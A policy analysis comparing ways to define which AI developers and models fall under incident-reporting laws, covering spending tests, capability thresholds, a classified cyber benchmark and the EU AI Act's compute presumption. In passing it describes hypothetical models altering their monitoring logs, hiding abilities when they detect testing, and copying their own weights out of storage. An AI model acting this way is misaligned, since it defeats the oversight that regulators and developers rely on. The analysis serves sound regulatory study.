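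Alder avoids the heavier duties because both laws require a minimum revenue, yet a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. If the FRONTIER Act required a company to meet either the revenue test or the spending test, instead of both, Alder would count as a large developer, but so would the retailer. Removing the revenue test and keeping the $1 billion spending test would cover Alder, Birch and Cedar but not the retailer. This would burden few struggling start-ups, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety plan.

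California's test can also miss a company that grows quickly. If a developer's revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028. The monthly federal test would cover it sooner. The federal Under Secretary could raise the dollar thresholds but not lower them, as with the compute threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must also consider in its yearly advice whether the definition of a large developer covers "well-resourced frontier developers". Alder would seem to fit that description, so the department has grounds to recommend a spending test.

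### Regulating companies instead of models

A spending test could also replace the compute threshold, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes. Its sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The dollar figure is only an illustration. The test has no revenue condition and doesn't require the company to have trained a model of any particular size. Cedar, which spends $4 billion a year, would qualify. Alder spends $1 billion a year and would qualify once it planned to spend slightly more. Birch, which spends about $670 million a year, would not qualify.

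They argue that a legislature can keep track of companies more easily than models. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect this group to change more slowly than its products. A compute threshold also requires technical decisions, such as whether to count a failed training run twice when engineers restart it, or what to count if a model keeps learning after release. A spending test avoids those decisions but requires others, such as how much of a data center's cost to count as development spending if it both trains models and serves customers.

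Ball and Ramakrishnan's more important argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret algorithm that a foreign government could use to build its own powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have a highly capable agent with little information about biological weapons and a weaker model with a lot, and the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. A drugmaker's actions, by contrast, usually don't make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulating drugs one product at a time makes more sense.

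This approach would change what must be reported as well as which companies must report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it is training, storing or deploying. It would also disclose major decisions between those dates if they were likely to add substantial capability or risk. Nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. If engineers at a covered company caught a small distilled model altering its monitoring logs, the company would have to disclose this even though the model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

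The American laws use company size only to assign the heavier duties, and they still cover only developers of frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixed test of this general kind could be a sensible intermediate step. California already uses a broader rule in SB 53's employee protections, which apply to serious dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. An engineer could therefore be legally protected for telling the attorney general about the distilled model, even though the company had no duty to report it.

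Another proposal, in the legal publication Lawfare, would create a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer. The organization would enforce the rules itself, and developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

### Companies that a size test misses

The main objection to the company-based approach is that a small company may build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they have no very good answer for the remaining risk, and favor investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Caputo observes that developers are relying less on ever larger initial training runs, which strengthens the objection. A capable model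 that was cheap to produce would fall below both a spending test and a compute threshold, so combining the two gives little protection against it.

Foreign models are hard to cover for different reasons. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so a Chinese company that released the weights of a frontier model would have to report incidents involving it. But a company that gives its model away may have too little revenue to count as a large developer, and the state laws provide fines only for large developers. Even if the company is large, an American state may be unable to inspect its accounts or collect the fine. The FRONTIER Act counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and a foreign developer might argue that this excludes wages and chips it paid for at home. The developer may also never learn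 what happens to copies that other people run on their own machines, and those people have no duty to report unless they are frontier developers themselves.

A large company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious when so few companies are involved. The state laws address the simplest form of evasion by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but it defines them as companies linked "through an intermediary" and omits the states' words "directly or indirectly". If a conglomerate with $10 billion in yearly revenue owned Alder directly, Alder would be a large developer in California. The federal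 bill, read literally, would count the conglomerate's revenue only if there were a holding company in between. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by copying the states' definition.

A genuine spin-off is harder to handle. If the conglomerate gave up control of Alder, the conglomerate's later revenue would no longer count toward Alder's total in either the California or the federal system. The FRONTIER Act does not settle whether revenue from the years before the separation still counts. The bill makes emergency orders binding on a developer's successors, but its size tests don't mention successors.

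The size tests may not apply to companies that fine-tune other developers' models, because the state laws may not count those companies as frontier developers. If so, the revenue of a $20 billion bank that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model would be irrelevant. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test could cover the bank if it spent more than $1 billion a year on such work. It would not cover a company that spent $5 million removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model. A law could cover that company only by taking into account what the modified model can do.

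## Setting a threshold by capability

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, mainly by what they can do. The bill sets no numerical threshold for compute, revenue or spending, so it might cover a small company that strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model.

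### What the bill asks of the Secretary

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill gives the Secretary 180 days after enactment to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" for identifying models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and that designate those models and developers as covered. The Secretary must give "particular weight" to whether a model can engage in, or presents a significant risk of, the activities that the bill makes reportable. The press release from the sponsor's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, mentions only capability thresholds. The words "or other" would also allow thresholds based on compute or spending, but the "particular weight" clause would make it hard to rely on those alone.

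Four of the reportable items involve testable abilities: helping with cyberattacks, automating AI research, evading human oversight, and helping with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The Secretary can add items by regulation, and each addition would also widen the range of models the thresholds should cover.

It is unclear how designation would work. The regulations could automatically cover any model that reaches a stated test result, and developers would have to work out whether their models qualify. Or the Secretary could name each covered model in a regulation. Developers would then know which models are covered, but an agency usually has to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before issuing the final one, which takes months. A developer could release a model's successor before the Secretary finished designating the original. The automatic version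 is more workable, and the text seems to allow it.

The clause on modified models needs rewording. It covers anyone who substantially modifies "a covered model" in a way that the Secretary determines causes it to meet a threshold, but a covered model will normally have met one already. If the open-weight model was below every threshold until the small company changed it, the company didn't modify a covered model. The Secretary would have to argue instead that the company "develops or trains" one. Deleting "covered" from the clause would solve the problem.

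### From a capability to a cut-off

For each capability, the Secretary would have to choose a measurement, set a cut-off, and decide who runs the test and when. The bill doesn't specify any of these. The table gives one plausible test for each capability.

| Capability | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Count the software flaws the model can exploit | Scores rise with more attempts and better tools |
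| Weapons | Compare what novices can plan with and without the model | Testers can't safely carry out the whole task |
| Automated AI research | Give the model and human engineers the same research tasks | Short tasks may not predict months of research |
| Evading oversight | Give the model a chance to disable its monitoring | The model may recognize the test |

Some of these measurements already exist. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry. The company Scale produced it with the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Automated AI research will be harder to test because the bill refers to what a model can do "when unprompted". Nearly every test begins with a prompt, so the Secretary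 would probably have to read the phrase as "without detailed guidance".

The ability to carry out cyberattacks has influenced federal policy more than any other AI capability in 2026. In April, Anthropic judged its model Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release and let only the government and a few dozen companies test it. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the model reportedly found exploitable flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems. Any sensible threshold would cover Mythos 5, but it is harder to decide whether to cover models that have only some of its capabilities.

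Some companies have written their own capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "High" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. This describes the danger well, but OpenAI still has to judge which test results are enough to show that a model has reached the threshold. A company can make that judgment under its own policy, but a regulation that exposes other companies to fines needs a more definite threshold.

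Suppose the Secretary collects 50 serious flaws in widely used software, all discovered too recently to appear in a model's training data. Testers give the model a copy of each program and a set of hacking tools. They count the flaws for which it writes a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in). The regulation covers any model that succeeds on at least 20.

The Secretary would have to justify the number 20. The bill refers to capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" attacks, which implies a comparison, but it doesn't specify what to compare the model with. Even a mediocre model might be a large help to a criminal who has no AI. But a new model that exploits 22 of the 50 flaws adds almost nothing for a criminal who can already download a free model that exploits 25. Comparing a new model with those already available is a better guide to how much damage it will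 do. But it would let coverage shrink as dangerous models spread, and the government would hear less about incidents just as they became more common. For a reporting law, a fixed cut-off seems better.

The Secretary must also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. If two versions of a model differ only in what they refuse to do, testing with safeguards on might cover one and exempt the other. The bill allows either approach because it lets the Secretary consider a model's capabilities or the risk it presents. Testing without safeguards is more cautious, and it would also cover a model with public weights, since anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away.

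A model can be dangerous before its release, because the developer's engineers may use it for months and thieves may steal it. A test shortly before release would come too late, so the regulation should require tests at intervals during training and before any substantial internal use. It should also require new tests after further training, and when someone gives the model better tools or much more computing power for inference. Otherwise, a model that exploited 15 flaws at release could later exploit 30 and still not be covered by the law.

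### The case for testing what models can do

The best argument for a capability threshold is that it measures what legislators are worried about. California's law misses the distilled model in the compute example, but if that model exploited 22 of the 50 flaws, a capability threshold would cover it on the same terms as the larger model it was distilled from. The threshold would also cover a company that had never trained a frontier model but had built a dangerous model from somebody else's weights.

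A capability threshold can also leave out large models that do little harm. A company might spend 2 × 10^26 operations on a general-purpose video generator that can't write software or explain chemistry. The states' definition of a frontier model arguably includes it, but it would fail all four tests in the table, so the developer would have no reporting duties. The office receiving reports could then concentrate on other companies.

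Efficiency gains make a compute threshold obsolete but not a capability threshold, because a model that exploits 20 flaws is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. But the gains do bring more and more developers over the capability threshold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, a model that costs $70 million to train would cost about $9 million four years later, even if hardware got no cheaper. The threshold could then cover university laboratories and small start-ups. This is the right result if their models are as dangerous as the frontier models of 2026, but Commerce would have to deal with many small developers that have no compliance staff. It could exempt them only by deciding that some dangerous models don't need to be reported on.

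### How far the tests can be trusted

Results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model exploits 12 of the 50 flaws when it gets one attempt at each. If all the flaws are equally hard, its chance of success on any attempt is 24 percent, and its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.24)^k

With two attempts, the chance of exploiting each flaw is 42 percent, so the model should exploit about 21 flaws and cross the cut-off. With ten attempts, it should exploit about 47. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but a tester could still change a model's legal status by trying again. Better tools have a similar effect. Specifying the number of attempts, the tools and the budget in the regulation would fix this, if they are set at a level that a serious attacker could afford.

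In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) released a Senate bill that defines a frontier model more broadly, as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. It sets no compute threshold. The words "could be modified" keep a developer from escaping coverage through inadequate testing. They also create uncertainty, because failed attempts to modify a model don't prove that a better modification wouldn't work.

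Chance affects the result too. A model that averages exactly 20 successes over many runs will score 16 or lower in about one run in six. If its developer could run the test five times and submit the lowest score, the model would fall below the cut-off about 95 percent of the time. Commerce could prevent this by requiring developers to report every run and using the average, or by covering any model that scores close to the cut-off. Adding more flaws to the test would also help, but there may not be many that are serious, recent and unknown to the model, as the test requires.

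A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It might hide its skill at hacking, or leave its monitoring alone only for the duration of the test. Testers can make the test resemble ordinary work, train the model on a few correct solutions to bring out abilities it isn't using, and compare the results with records of real use. These methods work better for hacking, where testers know what success looks like, than for deception, where good behavior might be genuine or a response to being watched. A threshold for evading oversight would therefore be the least reliable of the four. This is awkward for the bill, because the government would especially want to hear about a model that can deceive its testers.

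Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every new model scores close to full marks, so it can't show which is stronger. This matters less for a coverage rule than for research. If every new model exploits 45 of the 50 flaws, they are all above the cut-off, and the regulation covers them as it should. Leaked answers are more damaging, because a model trained on the solutions may score 45 without being able to attack anything new. Government testers can guard against this with private data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A collection of recent software flaws would still need constant replacement, since developers fix flaws and researchers publish them.

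The bill's largest gap is that a developer can avoid coverage by not testing its models. The bill doesn't require anyone to test a model that the Secretary hasn't designated, or to tell the Secretary that such a model exists. The Secretary could demand records from a developer "subject to this section", but a developer with no covered model would argue that it isn't subject to it. Companies have some commercial reason to test for hacking skill, because paying customers want help finding software flaws. Few legitimate customers want help designing nerve agents, so a company that wanted to avoid the law would have little reason to test for that skill. The Secretary could try to require testing through the power to issue regulations "necessary to carry out" the act, but an explicit duty in the statute would be safer.

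### Whether a company can know it is covered

A developer can calculate its planned training compute before it buys any chips, but it can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. A pure capability threshold can't fully meet that standard. Developers can forecast capabilities from smaller models and from early versions of the same model, but a forecast of 17 successes, give or take 5, doesn't settle whether the model will be reviewed.

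This kind of uncertainty does more harm under a licensing law than under a reporting law, because a company that unexpectedly needs a license may have to delay a product and disappoint customers. To report incidents, a company needs a procedure for noticing them and someone to write to Commerce. It could set these up in advance, at fairly low cost, for any model that might cross the cut-off.

The government may lose more than the company does, because the bill sets no duty to report what happened before designation. Suppose a model starts altering its monitoring logs in the second month of training, the developer first tests it in the fourth month, and it becomes a covered model in the sixth. The developer might have to report the behavior if it continued, but a single early episode could stay secret. California's law partly addresses this by covering developers that have not yet passed its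 compute threshold but intend to. The Secretary could similarly designate a developer as soon as its own forecasts, or its previous model's results, suggested that its next model would cross the cut-off.

Companies could also get notice by asking the government. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary process in which developers can ask whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The AI Incident Reporting Act has no such procedure, though the Secretary could probably create one by regulation.

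### The executive order's classified threshold

The executive order uses a capability threshold but doesn't disclose it. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure and doesn't address weapons, automated AI research or evasion of oversight. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't create a mandatory license.

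The order doesn't define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service also warned that the process could miss models if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly. The White House finalized its framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November the administration still declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An earlier private preview largely excluded open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework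 is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

If the test questions were published, developers could train on them, and the list of exploitable flaws would help attackers. De Mooy proposes keeping the tests classified while publishing the threshold that triggers review. She compares this to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules without revealing how it assessed products. The comparison only partly holds, because an engineer can read a key length off a product's design, while "20 of 50" means little to a developer who can't see the 50 flaws. Commerce would also need to publish a practice set of similar difficulty so that developers could estimate their scores.

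*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, quotes a less flattering explanation of the secrecy from Dean Ball, one of the two writers who proposed regulating companies instead of models. He bet that officials had classified the benchmarking to hide that they wouldn't agree on any threshold better than 10^26 operations. Nobody outside the process can check this while the framework is unpublished.

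The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centers have secure facilities and cleared staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The same arrangement would suit the AI Incident Reporting Act. Commerce would write the test, a research center would run it, and the developer couldn't choose its best result. The extra step would take time and money, which the bill doesn't provide.

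### Leaving the definition to an agency

Congress often leaves such technical decisions to agencies, but a developer that disliked the thresholds could sue on several grounds. The broadest is that Congress has given away its power to make law. The Supreme Court allows Congress to delegate decisions if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court unanimously upheld a statute that directed the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The AI Incident Reporting Act directs the Secretary to identify models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and it lists worrying activities. This is at least as specific, so the challenge would probably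 fail.

A dispute over the meaning of the statute is more likely. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law and to decide its meaning themselves. But the Court also recognized that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. Judges then decide how far that power extends and whether the agency used it reasonably. The bill expressly tells the Secretary to set thresholds, so a court would be unlikely to replace a cut-off of 20 with its own number.

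The Secretary's legal position would be weaker in borderline cases. A court might decide that large-scale fraud is not a matter of "public safety", or that a team of cooperating models is not "a model". The second question could soon matter, because a group of models may be able to carry out an attack that none could alone. De Mooy argues that reviewing models one at a time misses this risk. Warner's bill covers it by including systems that combine several models, and Moran could borrow the wording.

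A regulation requiring undesignated developers to run tests would be the most vulnerable, since the Secretary would have to find that power in general language. Bullock (2026) gives a similar warning about the Great American AI Act in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thought Commerce might use its broad rulemaking power to make companies act on their auditors' findings. But he also thought that courts had grown skeptical of reading rulemaking power so broadly, and that a clear provision in the statute would be far better.

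Courts also require an agency to explain its choices. If the Secretary set the cut-off at 20, she or he would have to publish reasons connecting that number to a significant risk and answer serious objections from the public comments. A cut-off based on a test score is harder to justify than one based on a simple factual measure, because nobody knows exactly how much damage a model that exploits 20 flaws will cause. Judges usually defer somewhat to agencies on technical predictions, but the Secretary would still need evidence, such as results for models that criminals have already used.

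Vagueness is a separate problem. Constitutional due process requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law demands before punishing them, although courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation of businesses than in criminal law. The bill probably gives enough notice, because nobody has a duty to report until the Secretary designates a model. A regulation that covered any model able to "materially accelerate" cyberattacks would be easier to challenge in court, and using a stated test, a fixed number of attempts and a cut-off instead would make it much safer. A secret threshold would be hard to defend as the basis for a fine, even if it is acceptable for a voluntary program.

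The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these disputes by delegating less. Congress would write the initial compute, revenue and spending figures, and the Under Secretary could only increase them. Rep. Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". A 2024 bill in Congress would have kept even more control with legislators. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended to Congress changes to the definition of a covered model, based on models' capabilities. But Congress might take years to act on a recommendation.

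### The 180-day deadline

The bill would give Commerce about six months to choose tests for several capabilities, try them on current models, propose cut-offs, consider comments and issue final regulations. In that time it would also have to issue compliance guidelines and set up procedures to protect sensitive information. The FRONTIER Act also sets 180-day deadlines for three rulemakings, but none requires the agency to invent a measure of danger. If Commerce missed the deadline, no model would be covered and no developer would have to report anything, so developers would have little reason to help it finish on time.

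Commerce has some of the capacity it needs. Bullock considers the department's long rulemaking experience a major advantage over the states, but he argues that the government can't build technical expertise in days or even months. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing office, while the AI Incident Reporting Act authorizes no money. On June 25, the day Moran introduced the reporting act, the House science committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The two bills would work better together, since Obernolte's would help pay for the staff that Moran's would need.

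More staff wouldn't make the department independent. Bullock doubts that Commerce would treat frontier safety as a priority under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally signaled skepticism about it. De Mooy reports that days after the June order, the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November, the White House had asked officials at CAISSI, apparently the same center under a new name, to report informally to one of its offices. The June order that restricted access to Anthropic's models shows what can happen when officials act without published criteria. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

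Political control matters more for a capability threshold than for a compute threshold because small technical choices can decide who is covered. An official could favor a company by setting the cut-off just above its latest score, or punish one by allowing its model more attempts at the test. Publishing the method and the reasons would make this easier to detect and to challenge in court. In comments on California's draft expert report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended that legislators choose a capable body to update coverage rules, require regular reviews, and give that body the information and expertise it needs. The AI Incident Reporting Act designates a body and includes a duty to consult experts, but it contains none of the other recommended measures.

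A Secretary short of time and staff might use a compute threshold instead. The Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a rule proposed in 2024 under President Biden, took much the same approach. Its underlying definition concerned tasks that pose a serious risk to security, but the reporting duty applied only to models that met "technical conditions" the department would issue and update, starting from the compute thresholds in Biden's executive order. Moran's bill would permit a similar threshold as one of its "other" thresholds. But if the Secretary used only compute, a challenger could argue that the regulation gave no weight to what the models can do.

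## Combining compute and capability: the European Union's method

The European Union's AI Act starts with training compute and uses capability to correct the result. It presumes that every model above a compute threshold belongs to the regulated group, but a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The law therefore covers the largest models before officials have agreed on how to test capability, which a pure capability threshold could not do.

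### From presumption to designation

The regulated models are general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws.

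A developer planning to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, bases this rule on the advance planning that large training runs need. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it.

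The developer can argue, when it submits its notification, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The maker of the video generator in the earlier example would have a reasonable case, though it might still have to address the risk of fake videos, since the Commission counts harmful manipulation among the systemic risks. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are too weak. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and specifies no test that would settle the question. It also requires the developer to submit its arguments with the notification, which may be due before the model is finished and can be tested.

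For models below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

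The criteria have no fixed weights, so the Commission could designate a dangerous model that was cheap to train without first writing a benchmark and defending a cut-off. But a developer below the threshold can't predict whether its model will be designated. Many of the criteria measure size or popularity, which wouldn't help identify a small, little-used model that was good at designing nerve agents. A developer that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

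Modified models are less of a problem in the EU than in California. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that these are cases where the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the earlier example, a second company added 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9.6 × 10^25, or about a tenth. That company would probably have no duties of its own, but the original developer would, because its model is far above the EU threshold. In California, possibly neither company would have to report.

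The Commission can also add benchmarks and raise or lower the threshold, whereas the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act can only raise it. Under the procedure restated in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Changes are meant to keep the threshold at the "state of the art", so, as in California, it will probably rise as the largest models grow.

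### How much of the procedure is in use

The public record shows the presumption being applied, but not the corrections to it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions neither a list nor any model the Commission had designated. At the time, the scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, had only recently held its first meeting.

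The Commission's research arm did some of the groundwork in six studies released in October 2025, on subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the number of users a model reaches (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating models down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document.

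The EU therefore relies mostly on a compute threshold that may already be too low for its purpose. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, raised this problem in a July 2025 statement that accompanies the chapter. They had written it for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a fast way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds based on capabilities. Their objection concerns the full set of duties, including model evaluations and a detailed safety framework, and is weaker when applied to reporting alone.

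### What a second stage gains and loses

To compare the possible combinations, suppose there are 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A test finds 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If the government tests all 100, on average it catches 8 dangerous models and wrongly flags 4.5 harmless ones.

Now suppose the 20 largest models include 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, and the government tests only those 20. On average, it catches 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 harmless ones. The government does a fifth of the testing, and about 91 percent of the models it flags are dangerous, compared with 64 percent when it tests everything. But it misses 3.6 dangerous models instead of 2, because two are never tested and an average of 1.6 of the eight it tests pass.

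A compute threshold with no test would cover all 20 large models, of which 8 are dangerous and 12 are harmless. Testing all 100 models would catch the same number of dangerous ones. Adding the test to the threshold would exempt 11.4 harmless models and 1.6 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if the law requires expensive audits, but it looks like a mistake for incident reporting, where covering a harmless model adds little burden.

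The EU's rebuttable presumption can be stricter than a single test. If the Commission let a large model leave the group only after it had passed two independent tests, a dangerous model would have a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of leaving. Even if every developer tried to leave, on average 7.7 of the 8 dangerous models would stay, along with only 1.2 of the 12 harmless ones. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a model that hides its abilities from one test may well hide them from the next.

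Designation applies to the smaller models. Suppose the Commission picks 10 of the other 80 to test because they have many users or because researchers have complained about them. If one of the two remaining dangerous models is among the 10, designation adds an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 0.45 harmless ones to the 20 that the threshold already covers.

A legislature could also start with a capability test and add a compute safe harbor, a level below which no model needs testing. If the safe harbor exempted the 50 smallest models, one of them dangerous, testing the other 50 would catch 7.2 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 2. A university laboratory whose models fell below that level could be certain in advance that the law didn't apply to it. The government could not apply the law to the dangerous model in the safe harbor unless it also had the power to designate models.

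| Rule | Tests | Dangerous models covered (of 10) | Harmless models covered (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 100 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Compute threshold alone | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Compute threshold, then one test | 20 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Compute presumption, two passes to leave | 33 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Compute threshold plus designation | 10 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Capability test with compute safe harbor | 50 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

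On these numbers, compute plus designation suits a reporting law best. It covers the largest number of dangerous models while requiring little testing, though it also covers the largest number of harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act has the compute threshold but gives no one the power to designate a model below it. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce could adopt something like the EU's presumption by treating a compute figure as evidence of capability and letting developers rebut it. This would help answer an argument that the regulation ignored what models can do.

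The result depends on how well size predicts danger. If efficiency gains meant that only 5 of the 20 largest models were dangerous, the threshold alone would catch 5, and the threshold followed by one test would catch 4. Testing all 100 models would still catch 8. The Commission would then have to find the other half of the dangerous models through designation, and it has not yet shown publicly that it can find any.

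### Serious incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The provision, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days.

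A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Businesses have criticized many of these terms as vague or undefined, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). One death is enough to count as a serious incident, so the EU's definition covers much smaller events than the catastrophes that the American laws mainly address. But the harm must have happened, so deception such as altering monitoring logs would not by itself be a serious incident, whereas California's law can cover it even if nobody is hurt.

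The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. The table compares them with the limits in Article 73, which imposes a separate duty on makers of high-risk AI systems.

| Event | Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Article 73, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
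| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement" |

The code's five-day category goes beyond the Act's list of harms to include cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The code would therefore cover a hack like the one involving Hugging Face if the breach was serious, even if it injured nobody.

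A signatory's reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. The code also applies when the company suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood", so it can't wait for proof. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

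The code also requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to help users and companies that build on their models report problems. The American state laws do not require smaller frontier developers to conduct such a search.

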